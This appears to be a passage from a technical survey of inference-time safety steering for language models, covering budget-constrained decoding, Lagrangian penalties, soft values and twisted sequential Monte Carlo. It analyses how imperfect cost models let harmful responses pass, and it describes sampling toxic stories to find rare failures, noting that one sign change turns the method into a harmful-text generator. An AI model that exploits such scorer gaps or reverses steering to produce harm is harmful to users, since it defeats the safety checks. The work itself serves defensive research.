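The method matched best-of-K on a fixed prompt with 20% to 40% fewer model calls on LLaDA, a language model that fills in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On a toy problem with points in a plane, it needed a seventh as many calls. The theory also covers models that write one token at a time, but these reductions come from other kinds of model. The method also depends on accurate soft values, just as blockwise control depends on its prefix scorer.

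## Treating safety as a constraint instead of a penalty

Best-of-K and blockwise control rank text by a single score. If that score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, as in Mudgal and colleagues' dialogue tests, a harmful response could in principle still score well by being very helpful. Critics of this approach want to set a limit on harm and use helpfulness only to choose among the responses within it. Rectification also sets limits, but on the probability of each token instead of the harm in the whole response.

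### How a weighted sum can choose the harmful answer

Suppose one model scores responses for helpfulness and another scores them for harm. The system returns the response with the highest value of helpfulness minus $w$ times harm. Here are invented scores for two requests:

| Request | Response | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to get into a locked house | Lock-picking guide | 9 | 3 |
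| | Advice to call a locksmith | 4 | 0 |
| How much of a painkiller is safe | Usual dose and daily maximum | 6 | 1 |
| | Advice to ask a pharmacist | 5 | 0 |

With $w$ at 0.5, the lock-picking guide scores 7.5 and the locksmith answer scores 4. The locksmith answer wins only if $w$ is above 1.67, but any weight above 1 also makes the system withhold the painkiller dose, so no single weight gets both requests right. A harm limit of 2 gets both right because it rules out the guide and still lets the system choose the more helpful of the two painkiller answers.

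A limit has drawbacks too. It ignores all differences in harm below the limit, so a response with a harm of 1.9 ranks above a harmless one that is slightly less helpful. Someone also has to decide where to set it.

The limit can apply to the cost of every response or only to the average cost. Safe RLHF, a method that retrains the language model, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that keeping the cost of every possible response below a limit is hard to do with neural networks, so Safe RLHF and many later methods limit the expected cost instead. This is a much weaker guarantee, since an average limit of 2 would allow nine responses with a cost of 1 and a tenth with a cost of 11.

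### A budget for each response

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for the stricter limit. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the work in 2026 as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*. They treat generation as a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a second score and a limit on its total to the usual states, actions and rewards. The reward model still judges only the finished response. The cost model can also score unfinished text, so the system can catch a harmful response early. If $c(s_t,a_t)$ is the cost of adding token $a_t$ to the prefix $s_t$, the response must satisfy

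$$\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le B$$

where $B$ is the budget. The discount $\gamma$ makes later costs count slightly less. Ji and colleagues set it to 0.999, so a cost at the end of a 128-token response counts about 12% less than one at the start.

The system keeps track of the remaining budget in a number called the safety state, $z$:

$$z_0 = B, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

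With a budget of 10 and no discount, costs of 4, 3 and 5 reduce the remaining budget $z$ to 6, then 3, then −2. Once $z$ reaches zero, the system replaces the response's reward with minus infinity. Maximising this altered reward enforces the budget, so the constrained problem becomes an unconstrained one. In principle, $z$ adds no information because the prefix already determines the costs so far, but storing it means that no network has to recompute it.

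### What "almost surely safe" means

"Almost surely" means with probability one. A language model can write only countably many finite responses, so here it means that every response with a nonzero probability stays within the budget. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of going over budget would make a policy's expected reward minus infinity, because a billionth of infinity is still infinite. An optimal policy with a finite expected reward therefore never goes over budget.

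This guarantee covers the optimal policy for the altered reward, and finding that policy is a separate problem. A policy that ends every response immediately would also usually have a finite expected reward, so the theorem doesn't show that the safe responses will be any good.

A further theorem lets the system work with the language model's internal activations (its latent space) instead of the text. It assumes that the costs are bounded and never negative, and that the activations are enough to determine the costs and the next state. It also shows that as a finite penalty grows, the solution approaches the one for an infinite penalty, which matters because software cannot work with an infinite penalty.

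The condition that costs are never negative may not hold in practice. Ji and colleagues call it natural because a safety violation should incur a penalty, but the average costs in their tests are often below zero, so their cost model gives some text negative scores. Unless the system counts these as zero, harmless sentences could restore the budget that a harmful one had used up, and a response could exceed its budget partway through but still finish within it.

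### Searching for a response within the budget

The practical system, InferenceGuard, looks for good responses by sampling. It can use a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that takes the base model's activations and the remaining budget as input. One of its two outputs predicts whether any budget will be left at the end, and the other predicts the final reward. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five base-model responses to each training prompt, labelling every prefix with the outcome of the full response, much as CD-FUDGE does. Because the critic's two outputs are separate, developers can change the size of the penalty without retraining it.

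The search proceeds as follows:

1. The base model samples $N$ continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. The system gives a large penalty to any continuation that has used up its budget or that the critic expects to do so.
3. If no continuation is acceptable, the base model samples again, with a lower logit for any token that appeared in the same position in a failed attempt.
4. The system keeps the best quarter of the continuations by predicted reward and extends them, up to a total of 128 tokens.

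Unlike blockwise control, InferenceGuard can switch to another continuation it has kept if an early choice turns out badly. Without the critic, it scores the unfinished text directly with the cost and reward models.

### Results for InferenceGuard

Ji and colleagues tested the system on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set with 3,400 test samples. The base models were Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which did. The budget was 10. Most of the competing methods subtracted five times the cost from the reward, but the researchers also built versions of best-of-K and beam search that used the budget instead. Beam search here ranks sampled blocks by score and keeps several at each step. ARGS applies a reward model to unfinished text token by token, and the version in the table steers using only the cost.

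| Base model and method | Reward | Average cost | Within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpaca-7B**, no steering | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Best-of-500, penalty | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.2% | 145 |
| Best-of-500, budget | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.7% | 145 |
| Beam search, penalty | 6.58 | −1.02 | 50.2% | 32 |
| Beam search, budget | 8.29 | 0.64 | 58.9% | 39 |
| ARGS, cost only | 0.19 | −2.21 | 81.6% | 78 |
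| InferenceGuard | 7.08 | −0.63 | 88.1% | 65 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |
| **Beaver-7B-v3**, no steering | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Best-of-200, penalty | 6.61 | −3.62 | 85.8% | 58 |
| Best-of-200, budget | 9.01 | −2.98 | 97.8% | 58 |
| Beam search, penalty | 8.63 | −4.21 | 87.4% | 64 |
| Beam search, budget | 10.31 | −2.94 | 97.4% | 39 |
| ARGS, cost only | 0.01 | −3.27 | 98.4% | 90 |
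| InferenceGuard | 10.26 | −2.96 | 99.7% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

The best-of-200 results for Beaver support using a limit. The penalty produced a lower average cost than the budget, but more responses went over budget and the reward was lower. Ji and colleagues explain that the penalty makes already safe answers even safer, which lowers their reward, as happened with the painkiller answer in the example above. However, the comparison favours the budget methods because the safety rate counts responses that stay within budget, which is exactly what those methods enforce. A better choice of penalty might also have narrowed the gap.

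On Alpaca, the retries seem to matter more than the critic. With the same number of samples per round, beam search with a budget kept 58.9% of responses within budget, while InferenceGuard without the critic kept 88.1%. Adding the critic raised this by another 3 percentage points. On Beaver, beam search with a budget already kept 97.4% of responses within budget and had a slightly higher reward than InferenceGuard, although Ji and colleagues claim the highest reward for InferenceGuard.

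InferenceGuard takes about 60 times as long as the unsteered Alpaca model and 33 times as long as Beaver. A method can also reach a high safety rate by producing useless text. When a user asked how to crash the markets with a cyberattack on a bank, ARGS produced rambling fragments. Beam search with a penalty called the attack impossible and recommended spreading false rumours instead. InferenceGuard refused and mentioned the legal and economic harm.

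### Calculating the penalty from the limit

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, limit the expected cost instead. Their method, LARA, keeps the penalty but calculates its size from the limit, so nobody has to find it by trial and error. With the limit written as $\tau$, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

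Here $c(x,y)$ is the cost of a full response. The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price $\mu$, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost. The reward becomes $r - \mu c$, and the best policy for a given price has the familiar exponential form:

$$\pi_\mu(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda\left(r(x,y) - \mu c(x,y)\right)}$$

The right price minimises the dual function

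$$g(\mu) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{\lambda(r - \mu c)}\right] + \mu\tau$$

The slope of the dual function at $\mu$ is $\tau$ minus the expected cost under $\pi_\mu$. Raising $\mu$ never raises the expected cost, so a binary search can find the value of $\mu$ at which the expected cost equals the limit $\tau$. If the expected cost is within the limit at $\mu = 0$, $\mu$ stays at zero.

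For example, suppose the base model is equally likely to give a harmful answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or a harmless one with a reward of 1 and no cost. With λ at 2, the policy gives the harmful answer 88% of the time when the weight on the cost is 0, 50% when it is 1 and 12% when it is 2. Limiting the expected cost to 0.1 requires a weight of 2.10, and the policy still gives the harmful answer 10% of the time.

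LARA also uses the same penalty weight for every prompt, so it can't solve the problem with the lock-picking guide and the painkiller. It ends up with a weighted sum too, but the weight now follows from a stated limit.

To find the weight to give safety, Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a data set with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. They could test every candidate weight on the same samples. They then repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and chose a weight near the top of the results, in case prompts in actual use differ from these. This took about two minutes.

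They prove that the estimated Lagrange multiplier approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the error bound is very loose. Even if λ is 1 and the rewards, costs and multiplier never exceed 1 in size, the bound becomes useful only with more than nine million responses per prompt. The support for using 20 responses per prompt therefore comes from the experiments.

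Chittepu and colleagues say that the penalty weight corresponds exactly to the expected-cost limit for methods that score full responses, such as best-of-K. This is true of the exponential policy, which best-of-K only approximates. They acknowledge part of this mismatch, warning that the weight will be too high if best-of-K uses fewer samples than the calibration did. For tokenwise methods such as CD-Q, they call the weight a heuristic, because those methods already approximate the policy for whole responses.

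### Results for LARA

The base models were Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, both trained further to follow instructions. Best-of-K used 20 samples. Chittepu and colleagues report no time per response, but the system has to write 20 responses to deliver one. For Llama, they varied the limit:

| Limit on expected cost | Price | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
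| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none found | – |

The method met every feasible limit. In the main test, with a limit of −4, separate reward and cost models judged the answers to 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. Best-of-20 with the calculated cost weight gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't retrain the model. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a retraining method, and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF did better overall. With no weight on cost, best-of-20 gave very harmful answers. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 2 made the answers less helpful and only slightly safer.

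GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave nearly the same ratings to best-of-20 answers at all three penalty weights. Chittepu and colleagues argue that it fails to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. They therefore recommend the specialised models for judging the trade-off. But the result also fits a less favourable explanation, that the penalty weight mainly changes features that affect cost models' scores but not other judges' ratings.

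### What if the cost model is wrong?

Both methods are only as safe as their cost models. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to steer InferenceGuard and to measure its safety, so the 100% for Beaver means that this model scored no response as over budget. This is weak evidence that people would find the responses harmless.

Suppose 60% of the base model's responses are harmful, and the cost model passes 5% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones. About 8% of the responses that pass are then harmful, although the measured safety rate is 100%. Selection by reward can make this worse, as it does for best-of-K. If the harmful responses that pass are also the most helpful, a system that picks the most helpful passing response from 128 independent samples would return a harmful one 98% of the time. Real errors are less evenly spread across prompts, but a hard limit does not prevent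 harm that the cost model misses.

A limit is also useful only if the absolute level of the cost scores means something. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on pairwise comparisons, which don't determine that level, so a limit of −4 has no fixed meaning. They chose −4 for Llama, which was already fairly harmless, and 0.8 for Qwen, which needed a more permissive limit. These limits reflect what each model could achieve and don't establish how much harm is acceptable.

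Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves some risks, such as deliberate manipulation by users. They plan to study whether the guarantee holds against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

### When no safe continuation turns up

An optimal policy would choose a safe response if one existed, however improbable it was under the base model, but InferenceGuard can choose only from its samples. If one continuation in a hundred is safe, two rounds of 128 independent samples will miss it about 8% of the time. If one in a thousand is safe, they will miss it 77% of the time. After the last round, the system keeps the best continuations it has, even if none is within budget. This is one reason 9% of the Alpaca responses still exceeded the budget. Ji and colleagues concede that their theory doesn't establish how many samples the search needs, and they propose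 lowering the logits of previously failed tokens to speed it up.

LARA does not check individual responses, so best-of-K returns the highest-scoring sample even if all 20 are harmful. When the limit is too strict for the base model, as at −5 for Llama, no weight on the safety term can meet it, and the developer has to relax the limit or change the model.

Both methods could simply fall back on a fixed refusal. This would keep the response within the limit, provided the cost model scores refusals as harmless, but it wouldn't help the user. *Safety Game* treats the choice between a safe but uninformative answer and a helpful but risky one as a two-player zero-sum game, and calculates the best balance with linear programming. Its approach requires no access to the language model's weights or internal activations.

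## Which prediction should guide the next token?

Controlled decoding scores each token by the average reward the response would get if the base model wrote the rest, even though the system also steers every later token. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this average is therefore the wrong prediction for getting the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence over a whole response. They instead use the soft value, which accounts for later steering and can rank the same tokens in the opposite order.

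### Deriving the soft value

Over a whole response, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution works backwards from the end. When only one token remains, the system faces the tokenwise problem of controlled decoding, with the actual reward $r(s,a)$ in place of a predicted one. The best policy multiplies each base probability by $e^{\lambda r(s,a)}$, and the best achievable result is the logarithm of the summed weights, divided by λ:

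$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\lambda r(s,a)}$$

This is the expected reward minus the cost of the divergence, assuming that the system makes the last choice optimally. One token earlier, the problem is the same, except that $V_{\text{soft}}(s,a)$ takes the place of the reward. Multiplying by λ and taking the exponential of both sides gives

$$e^{\lambda V_{\text{soft}}(s)} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\lambda V_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}$$

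The right side is an ordinary average over the base model's next tokens. Each term in it is itself an average over the token after that, and so on to the end of the response, where the soft value is simply the reward. The whole chain therefore collapses into one average over the base model's finished responses:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\lambda r} \mid s\right]$$

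The best next-token policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{\lambda V_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}$. This is the controlled decoding formula with a different value in the exponent.

The chain collapses only because adding a token to a prefix always gives the same new prefix. In a game with dice, the system would have to average the soft values of the possible outcomes before taking the exponential, which gives a different result from averaging the exponentials. Zhou and colleagues credit this result to earlier work and present a way to learn the soft value as their own contribution.

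The soft value is never below the average reward. For small λ, it is roughly the average plus λ/2 times the variance of the reward, so it is higher for prefixes whose possible endings vary more in reward, where steering can make the better endings more likely. As λ grows, it approaches the highest reward the base model could reach from the prefix.

### A tree where the average picks the wrong branch

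Zhou and colleagues show the difference with a small decision tree. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. The average reward on the right is therefore only 0.05, so controlled decoding increasingly favours the left branch as λ grows. They prove in their first theorem that this method ends up with a reward of 0.1, while the soft-value policy goes right and follows the path to the reward of 1.

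If the base model chooses each branch half the time, the two policies compare as follows:

| λ | Average value: reward | Average value: KL | Soft value: reward | Soft value: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 3.69 |

At λ = 1 the choice of value makes almost no difference. At λ = 5 controlled decoding still does fairly well, because it goes right 44% of the time and its steering then usually leads to the good path. Its reward peaks at about 0.47 and falls as λ increases further, so in this tree stronger steering eventually makes the output worse even though every prediction is exact. The soft value also reaches the same reward with less divergence. At λ = 3.5 it reaches 0.45 with a divergence of 0.86, compared with 1.02 for controlled decoding at λ = 5.

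The second theorem concerns divergence. Let $p_L$ and $p_R$ be the base model's probabilities for the left and right branches. As λ grows, the divergence of controlled decoding approaches $\ln(1/p_L)$ and that of the soft-value policy approaches $\ln(1/p_R)$, so controlled decoding diverges more when the base model rarely goes left. These limits count only the choice of branch. On the right, the soft-value policy must also pick the one path in twenty that earns the reward, which adds $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, to its divergence. Over the whole response, controlled decoding has the higher divergence only if $p_L$ is below $p_R/20$, which means less than about 4.8%. If the base model goes left 1% of the time, controlled decoding ends with a reward of 0.1 and a divergence of 4.61, while the soft-value policy ends with a reward of 1 and a divergence of 3.01. Controlled decoding is then worse on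 both measures, as Zhou and colleagues claim. When the branches are equally likely, it is worse only on reward.

### The three tokens again

The tokens A, B and C had base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and led to a harmless ending with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0. Suppose a harmless response has a reward of 1 and a toxic one has a reward of 0. At λ = 2, the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ after token A is $0.2 \times 7.39 + 0.8 = 2.28$, which gives a soft value of 0.41, about twice the average reward of 0.2. The soft values for B and C are 0.95 and 1.

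The table compares the two policies. It assumes that the token after A, B or C determines whether the response is toxic, and that the system steers that token too. The divergence covers both tokens.

| Value and strength | A, B and C | Toxic responses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, λ = 2 | 0.26, 0.53, 0.21 | 9.9% | 0.40 |
| Soft, λ = 2 | 0.33, 0.49, 0.18 | 12.3% | 0.33 |
| Average, λ without limit | 0, 0, 1 | 0% | 2.30 |
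| Soft, λ without limit | 0.24, 0.55, 0.20 | 0% | 0.71 |

At λ = 2 the soft value penalises A less, because later steering can still keep most responses that begin with it from becoming toxic. The two policies differ mainly in how strongly they steer. Raising λ to 2.25 reduces the soft-value policy's toxic responses to 9.9% at a divergence of 0.39, so at equal toxicity its divergence is less than 3% lower than the other policy's.

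The two policies diverge at high λ. Controlled decoding always picks C, which the base model chooses only 10% of the time, because no other token is quite as safe. The soft-value policy becomes the base model with its toxic responses removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Since 49% of the base model's responses are harmless, the KL divergence of this policy from the base model is $\ln(1/0.49) = 0.71$ nats. Neither policy ever produces a toxic response, but the divergence for controlled decoding is more than three times as large.

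The probabilities in the last row are the same as those from FUDGE's multiplication rule. This is no coincidence. When the reward is 0 or 1 and $p$ is the chance of a harmless ending after a token, the weight is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda r}\right] = 1 + (e^{\lambda} - 1)\,p \;\propto\; p + \frac{1}{e^{\lambda} - 1}$$

At λ = 2 the added constant is 0.16, and at λ = 10 it is 0.00005, which leaves FUDGE's rule. For simple detoxification, a developer who already has an accurate predictor of toxic endings can use the soft value without a new network, by putting the same prediction into a different formula. The constant in that formula sets the steering strength, which FUDGE has no setting for. A reward with many levels, such as a helpfulness score, needs a new prediction because the average reward no longer determines the distribution of rewards.

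The two formulas differ most on hostile prompts. Suppose one token leads to a harmless ending 1% of the time and another 2% of the time. At λ = 10, controlled decoding favours the better token by a factor of only 1.1, while the soft value favours it by a factor of 2. If the chances are 90% and 100% instead, controlled decoding favours the safer token by a factor of 2.7, and the soft value by a factor of 1.1. Using the average therefore adds divergence to separate tokens that are both nearly safe, but hardly changes the token probabilities where harmless endings are rare.

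### What can be said for the average

Controlled decoding is optimal for the tokenwise problem that Mudgal and colleagues set out to solve. They acknowledge that this problem is more restrictive than the one for whole responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* also accepts that the method follows from a proper tokenwise formulation, although the method's policy is not the next-token distribution of the best policy for whole responses. The proof in *Q♯* therefore does not show an error in the derivation of controlled decoding. It does raise the question of why anyone would want to solve the tokenwise problem, since Mudgal and colleagues themselves judged their method by reward and divergence over whole responses.

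A better defence of the average is that it doesn't depend on later steering. The soft value treats token A as a modest risk because it is calculated on the assumption that the system will steer well afterwards. If the steering fails and the base model finishes the response, the soft-value policy at λ = 2 produces toxic text 31% of the time, compared with 26% for controlled decoding. Without a limit on λ, the figures are 25% and 0%. The average might therefore be safer when a scorer detects risk early but handles later tokens badly.

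This matters because no real scorer is exact. The soft value can also be hard to estimate from samples. At λ = 10, a response with a reward of 1 has 22,000 times the weight in the average of one with a reward of 0, so when good endings are rare from a given prefix, a few sampled responses can determine its estimate.

### Learning reward distributions

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, also called Q♯, learns the distribution of rewards that the base model would earn from each prefix and computes the soft value from it, which avoids fitting these enormous numbers directly. If the reward is 0 or 1, the network outputs a single probability and is trained with the usual loss for yes-or-no classification. For other rewards, the algorithm divides the range into bins, and the network predicts the probability of each. The distribution doesn't depend on λ, so a user can change the steering strength without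 retraining the network.

Q♯'s training target also stays fixed, unlike CD-Q's, because Q♯ learns from the rewards of finished responses, as CD-FUDGE does. Its training is therefore ordinary supervised learning.

The training texts come from several rounds of sampling:

1. The system picks a random position in the response.
2. The steered model writes the text up to that position.
3. The base model finishes the response, and the reward model scores it.
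4. The system adds every prefix from the switch onwards to the training data, labelled with that reward, and retrains the network on everything it has collected so far.

The steered model has to write the opening because it reaches prefixes that the base model seldom writes. A scorer trained only on the base model's text may be accurate on that text but wrong on those prefixes. The base model has to write the ending because the soft value is an average over the base model's endings, even though it describes what the steered model can achieve.

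Zhou and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of the algorithm approaches the optimal policy, provided that the network can represent the true reward distribution. The proof also assumes that the learning procedure's accumulated error stays small, which isn't guaranteed for neural networks. For rewards of 0 or 1, the error bound grows with $1/p$, where $p$ is the base model's lowest chance of success from any prefix and next token it might produce, so the guarantee is weakest when the base model rarely recovers from a bad start.

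### Results on mathematics

The main comparison of the two values concerns mathematics, not toxicity. Zhou and colleagues used a value network with 1 billion parameters to steer Llama models with 8 billion. They tested them on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on 500 competition problems from MATH. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and Q♯ used λ = 10. The accuracy figures are for one attempt per problem.

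| Base model and test | Base accuracy | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯'s advantage in accuracy is small. On MATH it is 7 and 11 problems out of 500, which could be chance in either test alone, although Q♯ leads in all four rows. The difference in divergence is far more convincing, since Q♯ diverges half as much as controlled decoding or less in every row. We would expect this from the three-token example when λ is high, because controlled decoding keeps diverging further to gain the last few points of safety, or here of correctness.

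As λ increased in tests on GSM8K, the divergence of controlled decoding rose sharply and its accuracy eventually fell below that of the unsteered model, while Q♯ remained stable. A developer could limit the damage by choosing λ carefully, but Q♯ was still more accurate at the same divergence.

At λ = 10, Q♯ is nearly identical to FUDGE's multiplication rule for these all-or-nothing rewards. For any token with at least a 1% chance of leading to a correct answer, the two weights agree to within half a percent. The results therefore favour multiplying by the predicted probability over putting it in an exponent, but they provide little evidence about rewards with many levels.

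Training details also affected the results. With squared error instead of the classification loss, Q♯ scored 0.9 percentage points lower on validation problems from GSM8K and 2.0 points lower on those from MATH. Training on only one prefix per response lowered the scores by 1.8 and 2.9 points, and a second round of data collection raised them by 1.2 and 1.1. These effects are about as large as the gaps between Q♯ and controlled decoding in the main test.

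The average value did just as well on another task, in which the model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. After ordinary training, the model picked its first step at random and followed that arm, which succeeds with probability $1/d$ when the star has $d$ arms. Both Q♯ and controlled decoding brought the accuracy close to 100%. Retraining the model with REINFORCE or RPO did not fix the problem.

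### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods from statistics, offers another way to use the soft value. It keeps many partial texts at once, copies the promising ones and drops the others. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply it to a target distribution of the form

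$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi$ scores the finished response. Choosing $\phi = e^{\lambda r}$ gives the optimal policy for whole responses. A "twist" $\psi(s)$ estimates the average of $\phi$ over the base model's endings to the prefix $s$, so the ideal twist is $e^{\lambda V_{\text{soft}}(s)}$.

Each partial text gets one more token from a sampling distribution $q$, which can be the base model itself. Its weight is then

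$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{q(a \mid s)} \cdot \frac{\psi(s,a)}{\psi(s)}$$

After each token, the system draws a new set of partial texts from the old one, with replacement and in proportion to these weights. When the base model does the sampling, the weight is the twist after the new token divided by the twist before it. In the three-token example at λ = 2, the ideal twist is 4.13 at the prompt and 2.28, 6.75 and 7.39 after A, B and C, which gives weights of 0.55, 1.63 and 1.79. Out of 100 copies of the prompt, about 60 continue with A, 30 with B and 10 with C. After resampling, about 33 continue with A, 49 with B and 18 with C, which are the proportions of the soft-value policy.

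The actual score $\phi$ replaces the twist at the last token, so a mistaken twist can waste samples, but with enough samples the result still approaches the target. Steering a single text token by token lacks this correction, because a bad choice stays in the text. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as a probabilistic extension of best-of-K sampling, which scores only finished texts.

The system can also use the twist during sampling by drawing each token with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\psi(s,a)$. With ideal twists, this is exactly the soft-value policy and every text gets the same weight, so resampling is unnecessary.

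Zhao and colleagues propose a contrastive method for learning the twists. It raises the twist on prefixes of texts from the target distribution and lowers it on prefixes that the current twists make likely. Target samples are usually unavailable at first, so the method approximates them by reweighting its own samples with the true score. The training loss penalises twists that miss parts of the target, which should keep the system from dropping a partial text that would have ended well.

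Their toxicity experiment tried to generate toxic stories, rather than avoid them, to find rare failures of a model. The base model was a small network of 33 million parameters trained on children's stories, and the prompt was "Once upon a time, there was a". The target was stories that a classifier gave a toxicity probability above 99%. Plain sampling could need hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Reweighting the base model's samples only at the end generally found none. Resampling along the way eventually gave nearly exact samples from the target, and building the twist into the sampling did so with far fewer texts.

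In a second test, the target weighted each story by its probability of being toxic. The researchers compared the distribution from different training methods with this target:

| Training method | KL from sampler to target | KL from target to sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Twists from soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| Twists from FUDGE's training | 3.24 | 2.00 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 | 1.12 |
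| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |

The first column penalises a sampler for writing stories that don't belong to the target, and the second for missing kinds of story that do. The last two methods train a generator directly, and PPO does best on the first measure because it optimises that measure. All three kinds of twist estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between them comes from how well each method learns it. The contrastive method also came closest to the target in writing one-star reviews, but the distributional policy gradient was clearly better at filling in missing text.

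These results don't measure how well the method would avoid toxicity. The closest practical case is a hostile prompt, after which harmless continuations may be as rare as toxic children's stories, and the method is designed to find rare texts. The researchers point out that changing one sign in the target turns a tool for harmless text into one for harmful text.

### Scoring partial responses directly

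ARGS applies a reward model trained on full responses to unfinished text, where its scores can be arbitrary. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* gives the extreme example of a model that scores every unfinished text as zero and every finished text correctly. This model would fit all the comparisons of full responses perfectly, but steering with it would affect only the choice of the last token, after the rest of the text had been written.

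PARGS addresses this by training the reward model on partial responses. It cuts both responses in a comparison to the same number of tokens and labels the beginning of the preferred response as preferred. This label is sometimes wrong, since a good response can start badly. With unlimited data, though, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a response with the first beginning would beat a response with the second. The scores then predict how each text will turn out, but these predictions reflect the endings in the preference data. If people or other models wrote those responses, the base model may finish the same beginnings differently.

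Even with perfect training, PARGS doesn't sample from the best policy for whole responses. Let $s_i$ be the first $i$ tokens of a response. The partial reward model defines a separate optimal policy for each length:

$$\pi_i(s_i \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(s_i)}$$

The probability that PARGS gives the next token is proportional to the ratio $\pi_i(s_i \mid x)/\pi_{i-1}(s_{i-1} \mid x)$. If both policies gave the prefix probabilities of the same distribution over full responses, this ratio would equal that distribution's next-token probability. That requires the exponentiated score of each prefix to equal the average exponentiated score one token later, up to a constant factor for each length. The soft value has this property by construction, but PARGS's training does not enforce it. The researchers accept the mismatch because the exact calculation sums over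 all possible endings, and their number grows exponentially with their length.

A separate reward model scored 100 responses per method in tests comparing PARGS with ARGS and the CD-FUDGE version of controlled decoding. When GPT-2 large summarised Reddit posts, PARGS reached an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 0.32 for controlled decoding. Best-of-10 reached 2.2 and PPO 2.41.

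The test most relevant to safety used the helpfulness and harmlessness data with Llama 2 as the base model, and PARGS showed only a slight gain. Its average reward was −0.88, compared with −0.97 for ARGS, −1.08 for controlled decoding and −1.42 for unsteered top-k sampling, with standard errors of about 0.2. Best-of-10 scored much higher, at 0.17. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to controlled decoding in 52% of comparisons and judged 8% to be ties. The reward combined helpfulness with harmlessness, so it doesn't measure how often the replies were harmful.

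### Training on the steered model's own text

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes iterative value refinement. Like Q♯, it is motivated by the fact that a scorer trained on the base model's text gets no training examples from the steered model. The base model first writes four responses to each prompt, and the scorer learns to predict the final reward from every prefix. The steered model then writes new responses with λ set to 2, and the scorer trains on those.

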